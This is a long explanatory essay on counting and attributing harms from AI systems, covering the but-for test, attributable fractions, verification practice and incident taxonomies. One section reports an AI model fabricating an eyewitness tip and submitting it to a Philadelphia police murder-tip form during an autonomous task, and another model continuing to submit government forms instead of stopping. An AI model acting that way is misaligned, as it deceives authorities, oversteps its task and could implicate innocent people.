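Much of the confusion comes from treating the event as one harm. If the fire crew's account is right, the taxis obstructed an emergency response, which Atherton and McGregor ordinarily treat as enough for an incident. The evidence that the obstruction also killed the patient is much weaker. A record could link the taxis to each harm separately, stating the first link with some confidence and leaving the second open.

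### The but-for test

Editors of the AI Incident Database use a *but-for test* to decide whether an AI system is implicated in a harm. They ask whether the specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. Atherton and McGregor define an implicated system as one that played an important role in the chain of events leading to the harm. It need not be the only or main cause.

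Other people's decisions can come between an AI system's output and the harm. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incidents from the database, requires a "direct link" between an AI system's behaviour and the harm, but applies the phrase to some long chains of events. In one, voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English-language test as suspicious. Human reviewers then ruled more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations based on the results. The test-takers probably wouldn't have lost their visas in this way without the software, so the software passes the but-for test even though officials made the final decision.

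The words "in substantially the same way" make the test easier to pass than it first appears. If a thief clones a young man's voice and persuades his grandmother to send A$5,000, the thief might have got the same money by impersonating him on the phone without AI. But she would not have lost it in the same way, so editors would record an AI incident. That makes sense for an archive of how people use AI to do harm. It is less helpful for measuring how much harm AI has added, because if voice cloning only replaced older tricks, AI incidents would rise while the number of people defrauded stayed the same.

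An editor also has to decide what would have been there instead of the AI system. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, the alternative could be an empty street or a taxi with a human driver. The taxi is implicated in every crash it has if the alternative is an empty street, because there would have been no collision without it. If the alternative is a human driver, the editor has to judge whether that driver would have braked in time. The choice matters less for the blocked ambulance, because most human drivers would have moved when they heard the siren. In less clear cases, editors should record which alternative they used.

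#### Two taxis in one street

But-for tests give the wrong answer when two causes are each enough to produce the harm, a situation philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose two driverless taxis from different companies stop one behind the other in the narrow street, and the ambulance is stuck behind both. If either taxi had been absent, the other would still have blocked the way. If editors test each taxi separately, they will conclude that neither is implicated, although the patient died because taxis were blocking the street.

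*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a *sufficient cause* as a set of conditions, called *component causes*, that together bring about an outcome. One sufficient cause of the patient's death is internal bleeding, a street with a single way out, and the first taxi blocking it. Another is the same bleeding and the same street with the second taxi. An editor who finds both complete combinations can implicate both taxis, because each is a necessary part of its own combination. A quicker method, which gives the same answer here, is to ask whether the patient would have lived if neither taxi had been there.

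The same problem arises whenever a person would have done what the software did. If a hiring program unfairly rejects a woman whom a prejudiced manager would have rejected at the next stage, she misses out on the job with or without the program. An editor could reasonably record that the program rejected her unfairly and add that she probably would not have been hired anyway.

#### Several systems, one death

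The opposite difficulty arises when several systems contribute to a harm and all of them are necessary for it. Suppose the patient would have survived a delay of up to ten minutes. Dispatch software adds four minutes by sending the ambulance from the wrong station, a navigation app adds another four by routing it onto a closed road, and the driverless taxi adds the last four. Removing any one of these delays would leave a total of eight minutes, which the patient would have survived, so all three systems pass the but-for test.

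Linking one death to all three developers is right for a record of the incident, but adding up the developers' totals would then count three deaths when only one person died. Totals by developer can be useful for finding companies whose products keep appearing in incidents. To get the total number of deaths, a researcher has to count each victim once.

In Rothman and Greenland's model, the strength of a component cause depends on how common the other components are, which also matters for comparisons between systems. A taxi that freezes when it detects flashing lights will rarely kill anyone in a city with wide roads and many hospitals. The same fault could be far more dangerous in a town with narrow streets and one distant hospital. A low death toll in the city therefore does not show that the software is safe to use in the town.

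### Developer, deployer and user

Casualty recorders look for an alleged perpetrator, usually an armed group. With AI, responsibility is often divided between the people who built a system and those who put it to use. Hoffmann gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that OpenAI builds on GPT-5 for an insurance company. OpenAI is the *developer*, the insurer is the *deployer* and the insurer's customers are the *users*. When people use ChatGPT itself, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, as Cruise was in San Francisco.

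The AI Incident Database has fields for developers and deployers but none for users. Atherton and McGregor's definition of a deployer includes anyone who intentionally used the system in the event, so editors list a criminal who uses a system to make a deepfake as the system's deployer. Hoffmann's scheme would normally classify the same criminal as a user who misused someone else's product. A researcher who compared the two sets of labels could wrongly conclude that deployers were responsible for far more harm in the database than in incidents labeled under Hoffmann's scheme.

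An editor often can't assign each kind of harm to a single role, such as faulty systems to developers and misuse to users. Driver-assistance software, for example, steers and brakes while a human driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Hoffmann reports that NHTSA found many crashes in which the software handed control back less than a second before impact. The driver was formally in control at impact, but no driver could have done much in that time. An editor who assigned responsibility to whoever was in control at impact would blame the user for a problem that NHTSA traced partly to the manufacturers' design choices.

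Editors can avoid this by recording what each party did and leaving courts and regulators to divide the blame. For such a crash, they would record that the manufacturer designed the handover, that the driver had stopped watching the road, and how many seconds the driver had to respond. Atherton and McGregor's fields allow more than one name, and responsibility for a single event can be shared among everyone named.

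### When AI only raises the risk

Harms are hardest to link to an AI system when the system makes a bad outcome somewhat more likely. The San Francisco fire department counted more than 70 cases of driverless vehicles interfering with its crews. A delay of a minute or two makes no difference to most patients but is fatal for a few. Doctors may be unable to tell which ones, since many people with the same injuries die even when the ambulance leaves at once.

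Epidemiologists deal with this problem all the time, because lung cancer looks much the same in someone whose smoking caused it as in someone who would have developed it anyway. They compare groups. Suppose that researchers follow 10,000 patients whose ambulances were stuck behind driverless cars, and 10,000 similar patients whose ambulances had a clear road. In the delayed group 1,300 people die, and in the other group 1,000. The *relative risk*, or RR, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people:

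RR = 13% ÷ 10% = 1.3

If the groups are alike in every other respect, about 1,000 of the delayed patients would have died anyway. The other 300 deaths are extra. As a share of all deaths in the delayed group, that is 300 ÷ 1,300, or about 23%. This share is the *attributable fraction*. In general, if R₁ is the risk with the exposure and R₀ the risk without it,

attributable fraction = (R₁ − R₀) ÷ R₁

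and dividing the top and bottom by R₀ gives

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

With an RR of 1.3, about 230 of every 1,000 deaths among delayed patients are attributable to the delays. The same formula gives the 500 extra rejections in the earlier hiring example, where the RR was 1.2 and the attributable fraction was one-sixth.

Suppose an editor has the files of 1,000 delayed patients who died and must decide, one at a time, whether the delay probably caused each death. If nothing in the files distinguishes one patient from another, the best estimate for every patient is 23%. No case reaches "more likely than not", so the editor records none of the deaths, even though about 230 of them would not have happened without the delays.

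A case can pass on these statistics alone only if the attributable fraction is over one-half, which requires an RR above 2. Some courts have used this threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that where vaccination more than doubled the risk, a given case was more likely than not due to the vaccine.

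A doubling rule produces errors on both sides of the threshold:

| Relative risk | Attributable deaths per 1,000 deaths among exposed people | Deaths an editor would record one by one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 167 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 231 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 500 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 667 | 1,000 |

At a relative risk of 3, every case passes, and the editor overcounts by a third of the files. A small rise in risk can also cause more harm than a large one if many more people are exposed to it, yet the editor would record none of that harm.

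Evidence about a particular patient can change whether a death should be recorded. If the taxi delayed the ambulance by six minutes and a surgeon's notes show that the wound was survivable for only another five, the editor has good reason to record the death, whatever the average risk. Group statistics are most useful when the files contain no such evidence.

### Why the fraction can be too low

The attributable fraction counts only *excess cases*, which would not have occurred without the exposure. This weakness matters a good deal for deaths. In a 1988 paper, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins distinguished excess cases from *etiologic cases*, in which the exposure played a causal part. All excess cases are etiologic, but some etiologic cases are not excess, because the person would have fallen ill or died later anyway. Greenland and Robins warn that excess cases can be a much smaller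 share of the total than etiologic cases.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. Here the exposed people are called Ann and Bob, and the study is assumed to last ten years. Ann dies in year two and her twin in year eight, while Bob and his twin both outlive the study. One person in each group has died, so the RR is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the exposure caused Ann's death and shortened her life by six years.

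Something similar could happen with the ambulances. If researchers checked only whether patients were alive after 30 days, a delay that killed someone today instead of next week would not show up in the figures. An editor applying the but-for test might well decide that dying a week earlier was a different harm. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts likewise tend to count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The paper also calls it a common fallacy to treat the attributable fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a particular person's case.

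The fraction also hides harm when a technology hurts some people and helps others. Suppose driverless cars delay some ambulances but speed up others by keeping traffic moving. A comparison between cities with and without driverless cars will show only the net effect. A relative risk of 1 could mean that the cars made no difference, or that they killed 50 patients and saved 50 others.

*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, therefore treats the fraction as a lower bound on the probability of causation if the person is typical of the group studied. An RR above 2 then puts the probability above 50%, but the probability could also exceed 50% when the RR is below 2. At an RR of 1.3, for example, the delay might have been a cause in more than half of the deaths, but the statistics alone cannot show it.

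Another post on Schachtman Law, a legal blog, concedes that Greenland's objections are "potentially true" but calls them speculative and points to scientists who have endorsed the doubling rule. On this view, anyone who believes that an exposure merely hastened a disease, or affected only some people, should produce a study of that subgroup. That is a fair demand of someone seeking damages in court, but a database editor does not have to rule for either side and can report the 23% as a minimum without knowing which deaths it includes.

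But the 23% is a minimum only if the relative risk is sound. If driverless taxis mostly operate in crowded districts where ambulances are slow anyway, some of the extra deaths in the delayed group will be due to the traffic. The same problem affects deaths linked to chatbots, since people who are already in distress may be more likely to confide in one. The relative risk could also be wrong by chance. If its plausible range runs from 0.9 to 1.9, the attributable fraction could be as high as 47%, or the delays could have done no harm.

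### What a record can say

A yes-or-no judgement that an AI system was implicated in a single case omits much of what an editor knows. According to its title, Incident 563 is a case where later accounts cleared Cruise of fault, yet the summary of the parties still lists the ambulance patient among those allegedly harmed by Cruise's system. Readers of the whole page will understand what happened, but someone who downloads the database and counts harmed patients may not.

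A graded link, attached to each harm separately, would fix this. The grades might look like this for a patient who died after a driverless taxi blocked an ambulance:

| Link to the death | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Established | An inquest finds that the patient would have survived if the ambulance had left on time. |
| Probable | The patient's doctor thinks that the delay made the difference, and the medical notes support this. |
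| Possible | The taxi delayed the ambulance, but nobody can tell whether the patient would have lived. |
| Unsupported | The patient's injuries were fatal whatever the ambulance did. |

The public evidence supports at best a "possible" link between Cruise's taxis and the man's death in San Francisco. The link between the taxis and the obstruction of the ambulance is stronger, though Cruise disputes both. Editors could revise each grade separately, and researchers could decide for themselves whether to count "possible" links.

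Researchers should describe harm to a population differently, with a statement such as "about 23% of deaths among delayed patients were attributable to the delays". They should include the comparison group, the length of the study and the range of uncertainty. They should not convert the figure into individual cases by assigning 0.23 of a death to each of 1,000 patients who died, because it describes the group and gives little information about any one patient. They also should not add the 230 deaths to those already in the database, because some of the same patients may be counted twice.

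## Checking sources and revising records

A recorder who grades the link between a taxi and a death as "probable" is relying on somebody's account. That account may come from a witness who saw the whole event, or from a website that copied another website. OHCHR has a demanding procedure for telling the two apart. The AI Incident Database's editors use a looser one, which suits their purposes but causes problems for anyone counting harms.

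### How OHCHR checks a report

Suppose a shell hits a bakery, and a shopkeeper across the street tells a recorder that six people died. The recorder first assesses the shopkeeper as a source, checking whether he saw the bodies or heard about them from someone else, and whether he supports one of the armies. OHCHR expects recorders to repeat this assessment every time they use a source, since someone who witnessed one attack may know only rumours about the next. It classes victims, eyewitnesses and official documents such as post-mortem reports as *primary sources*. Relatives, lawyers and the news media are usually *secondary sources*, because they learned of the event from someone else.

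The recorder then tests the information itself. The shopkeeper's story should make sense and fit what else the recorder knows. If he says the shell landed at noon but the hospital admitted the wounded at ten, at least one account is wrong.

After that, the recorder looks for corroboration. The general rule is to find two more sources that are reliable and independent of the first. If the first is a reliable primary source, such as a shopkeeper who saw the bodies, one more may be enough. The recorder's own observations can count as that second source, for example seeing injuries that match a survivor's story. OHCHR suggests that recorders in polarised places draw on people with different positions, such as a victim, a police officer and a doctor.

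As an exception, when nobody else can be found, a recorder may sometimes accept a detailed account from one victim or eyewitness if it is consistent with what people generally know about the incident and with a pattern of similar attacks. This is reasonable when an army has shelled the same district every night for a month. But the exception makes familiar kinds of attack easier to verify than new ones, so a recorder who used it often could exaggerate the pattern.

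Several reports may come from a single source. If ten news sites carry the story of the bakery, all ten may have taken it from one Reuters dispatch, and the Reuters reporter may have spoken only to the shopkeeper. OHCHR calls this *circular reporting* and warns that the risk is greater when sources are few. The recorder has to trace each report to its origin and count the origins.

Finally, the recorder applies a *standard of proof*, which is how sure they must be before counting a case. The UN prefers "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts require. The standard applies to the number of people killed, the place, the date and the link to the conflict. If the hospital's records support only four of the six deaths at the bakery, the recorder can count four and keep looking for evidence of the other two.

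### Ranges and grades

Sources may still disagree after all these checks. Iraq Body Count allows for this by giving minimum and maximum figures. Airwars, a British-based group that tracks civilian harm from military action in countries such as Syria and Libya, also grades each allegation. It grades a case "confirmed" if a military accepts responsibility, "fair" if at least two credible sources report it and there is evidence of military action nearby, "weak" if the claim comes from a single source, and "contested" if sources blame different sides. It marks a case "discounted" if the evidence suggests the dead were fighters or someone else was responsible.

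A range shows how uncertain the number of deaths is, whereas a grade shows how far to trust the allegation. Three invented air strikes illustrate why it helps to have both:

| Target | Civilians reported killed | Grade |
|---|---:|---|
| Market | 30–35 | Confirmed |
| House | 4–9 | Fair |
| Farm | 5–12 | Weak |

A cautious researcher who used only the confirmed case would report 30 to 35 deaths. Including the fair case would give 34 to 44, and including all three would give 39 to 56. The true toll could be higher than 56, because there may have been a fourth strike that nobody reported.

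AI trackers could use both devices, as long as the two ends of a range count the same thing. For example, Robodebt's 433,000 people with unlawful debts and 526,000 recipients of notices would not make a valid range.

### What four recorders do in practice

Casualty recorders do not always follow their own rules. Brealey (2020), in *Practitioner conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording*, assessed four organisations against the 58 Standards. They were Airwars; Nigeria Watch, which collects deaths from ten national newspapers; the Crisis Tracker, which relies mainly on a radio network linking more than 120 communities in central Africa; and a Guatemalan foundation that identifies the remains of people killed in the country's civil war. Brealey interviewed staff at all four organisations and observed the work of three.

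All four organisations fully met 15 of the 58 Standards. On another 11, three organisations conformed fully and the fourth partly. Results were mixed on 29 and poor on the remaining three.

The four organisations did worst on the first step of verification. The Standards recommend that recorders consider a scale for rating how reliable their sources are, but none of the four had one, and this was the only Standard that no organisation met even in part. Staff had an informal sense of which sources to trust, but Brealey warns that unspoken assumptions of this kind can make recording inconsistent. For example, one researcher might accept a local radio station's figures while a colleague treats them as propaganda.

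Two of the organisations often could not find several sources for an incident, typically because it happened somewhere remote. The Standards advise recorders to consider flagging single-source entries for readers. The organisations that regularly published such entries did not flag them explicitly, although readers could identify them from the list of sources or the description.

Other practices were stronger. All four had a process for corroborating data, a plan for handling disagreements between sources and a way to avoid counting a death twice. Three did not publish uncertain events until the facts were clearer, while the fourth published them with the label "contested".

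These findings probably make casualty recording look better than it is. Brealey worked for Every Casualty Worldwide, which had led the drafting of the Standards. The four organisations already knew the Standards and had agreed to be assessed, so other recorders may well do worse. It is therefore better to treat OHCHR's procedure as a goal for AI trackers than as the normal practice of casualty recorders.

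### One adequate source

The AI Incident Database requires only one adequate source, which must support the essential facts of the event. Editors must also be able to express any uncertainty without speculating. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look first for a public document that directly establishes what happened, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice. Their next preference is an independent news report with clear sourcing, followed by a local or specialist source with facts unavailable elsewhere. They accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

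Editors are supposed to consider whether a source is independent and whether it has an interest in the story. A company's statement, for example, may be good evidence of what the company did but self-serving about who was to blame. The guide also discourages editors from adding rewritten articles that contain no new reporting, which limits circular reporting, but it doesn't require a second source.

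Editors signal doubt by writing "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a claim comes from a pending lawsuit. If a regulator or court has formally found a violation, they can state the finding as fact. If a company settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing stays "alleged". Editors should also be careful about calling a video AI-generated when that is disputed, and Atherton and McGregor note that a detection tool's output may not be enough to settle the matter.

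This approach suits an archive of allegations because editors cannot demand a company's logs or wait for a court to finish with every case. A hospital manager choosing diagnostic software this month would rather read about a credible complaint now than a judgment in four years. Each incident has its reports attached, so the manager can read them and decide how much to believe.

A researcher counting 1,800 incidents cannot read every report, and cautious words are hard to turn into numbers. Incident 901 concerns a fraudster who posed as the actor Brad Pitt and persuaded a French woman to send $850,000. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes the database's full description, which uses "allegedly" and "reportedly" twice each. It is unclear whether the doubt is about the loss of the money, the use of AI or both. A researcher adding up fraud losses needs to know whether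 the money was lost, and also whether AI was used if the total covers only AI fraud.

Whether a database counts incidents with only one source can change its total considerably. Suppose it holds 1,000 incidents, of which 600 have independent corroboration and 400 depend on one source. If all the corroborated incidents are genuine but a quarter of the single-source ones are false, the correct total is 900. Counting everything gives 1,000, while counting only corroborated incidents gives 600. A researcher could get closer by investigating a random 100 of the single-source incidents. If about 25 turned out to be false, they could apply that rate to all 400 and estimate a total of roughly 900.

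To do this, the researcher would have to know which incidents depend on one source. The number of reports attached to an incident doesn't show this reliably because of circular reporting. A field for the number of independent sources would be more useful, and editors could fill it in when they add a report.

### Harms that never reach the database

Better checking can remove false entries from a database but cannot add the incidents it is missing. Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, and they caution that these are not a representative sample of AI harms. The database depends mainly on the news media, which favour surprising or controversial events. People submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news, and almost all the reports are in English.

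Atherton and McGregor acknowledge much of this. They expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and say it may under-represent harms that happen inside private organisations, affect marginalised groups or unfold "as ordinary administration". This last category includes many indirect and diffuse harms. For example, a benefits office that wrongly turns people away a few at a time gives newspapers few striking events to report.

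If newspapers reported half of all fatal crashes involving driverless cars but only one in 1,000 wrongful refusals of benefits, ten database records of each would represent 20 crashes and 10,000 refusals. The real reporting rates are unknown, so a researcher cannot correct for the difference by multiplying the number of records in each category.

The number of reports per incident is no better as a measure of public interest. It ranged from 1 to 58 in the data that Richards and colleagues used, and often a single prolific submitter had added many of an incident's reports. One such submitter said they stopped looking when new articles no longer contained anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. Individual enthusiasm may also affect which systems appear at all. The researchers found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings,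 and thought the focus on policing might reflect what a small team of editors had chosen to submit.

Casualty recorders have two partial remedies, which conflict. OHCHR tells recorders to keep expanding their network of sources so that they miss fewer deaths. But when a recorder gains contacts in a new province, the count can rise even if the violence does not. Nigeria Watch instead relies on ten national newspapers. It will miss deaths that those papers don't report, but a change in its count from one year to the next is less likely to come from a change in where its staff looked.

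AI trackers could keep accepting reports from anywhere for the archive, and separately search the same set of newspapers, in several languages, on the same schedule every month. They would use only the results of that search to measure trends. This would reduce the effect of their editors' changing interests on the trends, though changes in what newspapers cover would still affect them.

### Why companies keep quiet

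Developers and deployers of AI systems know about many failures that journalists never hear of. The AI Incident Database has tried to get them to contribute, and since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses to incidents. Richards and colleagues found 163 reports with this tag, spread over 48 incidents, but 97% of them did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, and others contained only remarks that a company made when a journalist or regulator asked. One of the few that did meet the definition was a report that a security company published after its robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre.

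McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability law for much of this silence. People who sue a company for damages must prove they were harmed, and a company that keeps a careful record of harms and their causes has already gathered some of the evidence they need. Their lawyers may be able to obtain the record through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. The risk has grown because in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the result.

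McGregor founded the database and has spent several years advising researchers and governments, so this explanation deserves some weight, though it is based on companies' incentives and not on a survey of their reasons. Companies would also stay silent if they feared bad publicity or didn't know about the harm. For example, a company might sell its software to a thousand employers and never ask what happened to the applicants.

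Many companies collect complaints, bug reports and other material that McGregor calls "incident analogues". They are advised to let in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could well make products safer, but outside researchers would still not learn how many people the faults had harmed unless a law required the company to report them.

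### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Companies sometimes disclose incidents that outsiders would otherwise have missed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In the form, the model indicated that the sender might have information about one of the killings. Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (2026) describes the tip more strongly, as an invented eyewitness account.

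The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model had sent it. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Without Anthropic's disclosure, it would probably have gone unnoticed.

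Several news outlets covered the story, but the essential evidence comes from Anthropic and the police. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic, but their website had stored a copy in July, long before Anthropic contacted them, so the copy is independent evidence that someone submitted the tip. Only Anthropic could identify the sender as Claude. Under OHCHR's approach, a recorder could reasonably treat Anthropic as a primary source and the stored tip as corroboration.

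Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping. Fortune reports that the company did not identify the site. An outside recorder therefore has no second source to check, and would have to rely on Anthropic's account or leave the case out. A grade such as "weak" would fairly describe the available evidence, even if Anthropic's account is accurate.

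The Philadelphia tip counts as an AI incident if it nearly caused harm. Atherton and McGregor define a near harm as a chain of events that could readily have led to harm had something outside the AI system not intervened. The spam marking was outside Claude, and a detective who received the tip might have wasted days on it or questioned an innocent person. Someone could object that police receive useless tips all the time and know how to discard them. There is a reasonable case for including the tip as a near harm, but it would be wrong to add it to a total of people harmed.

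### Which date to use

If editors did record the Philadelphia tip, they would date it 18 July, although the public heard about it in October. Atherton and McGregor give an order of preference for dates:

1. The date of the harmful event.
2. The date on which harm first occurred, for an ongoing episode.
3. The earliest identifiable event in a series.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation.
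5. The date of the first public report of harm.
6. The publication date of the source that editors used to create the record.

The order is sensible because the first three dates help show when the system went wrong, while the last three mostly show when people found out. But a chart of harms by year will mix the two kinds of date. An editor might date one faulty hiring program from its first unfair rejection in 2022, and a similar program from a lawsuit in 2026 because nobody knows when its unfair rejections began. The second program would look four years newer even if both went into use on the same day.

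Delayed harm is particularly awkward to record. If software misses a tumour on a scan in 2024 and doctors find the cancer in 2027, editors could use the scan's date for the incident. That is the right date for someone investigating the software, but every chart of 2024 incidents made before 2027 would omit the case.

Late discoveries also make recent years look safer than they were. Suppose that exactly 100 incidents happen every year. Editors learn of 60 in the same year, 25 in the next and the last 15 in the year after that. At the end of 2026, their records would show:

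| Year of incident | Incidents that happened | Incidents recorded by the end of 2026 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 100 | 85 |
| 2026 | 100 | 60 |

Incidents seem to have fallen by 40% in two years, although nothing has changed. A researcher can avoid this error by comparing years at the same age, for example by comparing the number of 2024 incidents in the database at the end of 2024 with the number of 2025 incidents at the end of 2025. In this example, the count is 60 for every year. The comparison requires either old copies of the database or the date editors created each record. It also assumes that editors have not become faster at finding incidents.

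### When the facts change

Casualty recorders expect their figures to change. OHCHR notes that recorders who work during a conflict typically continue to investigate incidents afterwards, which is likely to change the data. The UN mission in Libya warned in its 2019 report that its figures were probably incomplete and might change. Confirming that a missing person has died can take decades. The Guatemalan foundation in Brealey's study still matches remains to genetic and other profiles from the families of people who died in a war that ended in 1996.

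The AI Incident Database's editors can also add reports at any time, fill in the name of a developer who was unknown at first, or note a later court decision. Atherton and McGregor advise them to rewrite the description only if new information changes the essential event, the harm or AI's role. Notes on later developments are optional, so a reader can't assume that a description without one is up to date.

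Later reporting sometimes undermines the original story. For example, a politician might claim that an embarrassing recording is an AI fake, and a newspaper might repeat the claim before audio experts conclude that the recording is real. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause work on such a record or revise it to show the uncertainty. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, editors may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

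Removing withdrawn incidents makes the count more accurate, but it can hide how often the database's sources are wrong. If editors withdrew 30 of the 200 deepfake incidents they recorded in a year, a researcher would have good reason to be careful with the following year's deepfake records. Editors could preserve that information by keeping withdrawn incidents on a separate public list, with the date and reason for each withdrawal, much as Airwars keeps allegations it has discounted.

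## How AI incident taxonomies treat indirect harm

After editors accept a report, someone classifies it using a *taxonomy*, a set of categories and fields to fill in. Anything without a field appears only in the written description, where a researcher counting cases will probably miss it. Researchers often miss indirect harm this way, even when the taxonomy's definitions include it.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) reports that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's risk-prediction system wrongly accused thousands of families, who lost their benefits and fell into debt. In a hypothetical case, the system flags one mother, and officials stop her benefit and demand €30,000 back. Two years later the family loses its home, and a court places her son in foster care. The debt is a direct harm. The son's removal is an indirect harm because it resulted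 from the family's loss of income and housing. Investigators in this hypothetical have confirmed every step, so any gap in the record comes from the classification scheme and not from weak evidence.

### Three meanings of "indirect"

The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers both direct and indirect harm. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

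The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) adds two higher grades. A *serious incident* involves a death, a serious violation of human rights or something comparably grave. A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD accepts that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, which would cover a scandal made up of thousands of separate demands for money. But it doesn't say how many smaller incidents are needed, and it leaves each country to decide what counts as serious.

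The same paper treats near misses as hazards, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors record them as incidents. A driverless car that swerves just in time to avoid a crash would therefore add to the database's incident count but not to the OECD's.

The OECD's definition includes indirect harm, and its papers use the word "indirect" in different ways. In the definition, it describes how an AI system leads to harm. In a list of dimensions of harm at the end of the 2024 paper, it describes who or what is harmed. A direct impact falls on individuals, and an indirect one falls on a group, society, the environment or the public interest. The Dutch boy's removal would be a direct impact in that sense, because he is an individual.

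"Indirect" has a third meaning in the OECD's current reporting framework. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses "direct" and "indirect" to describe the AI system's role in the incident. An AI system is directly involved if it causes the incident, contributes to it or fails to act when it should. It is indirectly involved if the incident comes from misuse, overreliance, human error or a failure to comply with the law.

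Two of their examples show how this could confuse someone counting indirect harm. A traffic-management system that worsens congestion during an emergency response counts as directly involved, while a diagnostic tool that suggests a wrong treatment, which a doctor then accepts, counts as indirectly involved. Casualty recorders' distinction would reverse these labels, because the congestion harms a patient by delaying care, while the wrong treatment itself injures the patient. A researcher who filtered the reports for "indirect" would therefore find the patient given the wrong treatment but miss the one delayed by traffic.

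### What a reporter fills in

To build the framework, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing systems and kept 29. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The optional criteria include the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the amount of harm, with options for deaths, injuries, economic losses and the number of people affected.

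Someone reporting the Dutch family's case could choose "serious incident" for severity, tick the boxes for economic harm and harm to human rights, and select "children" in an optional list of affected groups. But no field shows that the boy was harmed through his family's debt. A researcher who downloaded the answers without the description would see that the incident involved money and children, and could easily conclude that the children had lost money.

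The number of people affected has the same problem. If 1,000 families fell into debt and 50 children went into care as a result, a reporter could enter 1,000, 1,050 or some larger figure that included every member of each family. Also asking how many people each type of harm affected would make the answers much more useful.

In practice, the OECD's news monitor does most of the classifying, and its procedure can easily miss delayed effects. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, when an event enters the monitor, a language model uses three news articles to write the summary and fill in the harm type, severity and affected groups. Software adds further articles for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

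If newspapers covered the mother's debt in 2024 and her son's removal in 2026, the entry for the debt would probably never mention the boy, and his removal might appear as a new, unlinked incident. Perset and colleagues also describe the monitor's severity field as mostly concerning physical harm, with values such as injury and death, so it would capture little of what happened to the family.

Researchers can repair some of these breaks later. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a method for pooling records from the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, using a language model to match records of the same incident. Later developments such as lawsuits and fines are treated as part of the original incident. Uncertain matches must be kept separate, because wrongly merging two records would erase an incident, while missing a match would only leave a duplicate. This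 rule is sensible for counting incidents, but it could leave the Dutch family's debt and the foster care in separate records unless an article explained the connection.

### Harm that an observer can verify

CSET's AI Harm Framework, which Hoffmann and Frase published in 2023, divides harm into tangible and intangible harm. *Tangible harm* is material, so an outsider can observe and verify it, as with a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income. *Intangible harm* usually cannot be observed directly. If a child watches a violent video, other people may see the child cry but not the psychological harm, which could occur even without tears.

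Whether harm is tangible is independent of whether it is direct, though the two distinctions are easy to confuse. A driverless car that breaks a cyclist's arm does direct, tangible harm, and the violent video does direct, intangible harm. If a driverless car blocks an ambulance and the patient dies, the harm is indirect and tangible. The grief of the patient's family, who weren't there, is indirect and intangible.

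Annotators using the framework also record whether harm definitely occurred (a *harm event*) or only had a reasonable chance of occurring (a *harm issue*). A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. The AI Incident Database's "AI issue" is a different category because it can include harm that has already happened.

Like Hoffmann's 2025 study, the framework requires a "direct link" between the AI system and the harm. There must be a clear chain of events from the system to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have happened without the system's behaviour. The Dutch boy's case qualifies if investigators have confirmed every step. An annotator could record the debt as tangible harm and his distress as intangible harm, but nothing in the core framework would show that one led to the other.

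Hoffmann and Frase recognise that one harm can lead to another. For example, they note that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment and so to financial loss. They also let organisations customise the framework if they document their changes. An organisation could therefore add a field naming the earlier harm that led to a later one, and other users could ignore it without losing anything.

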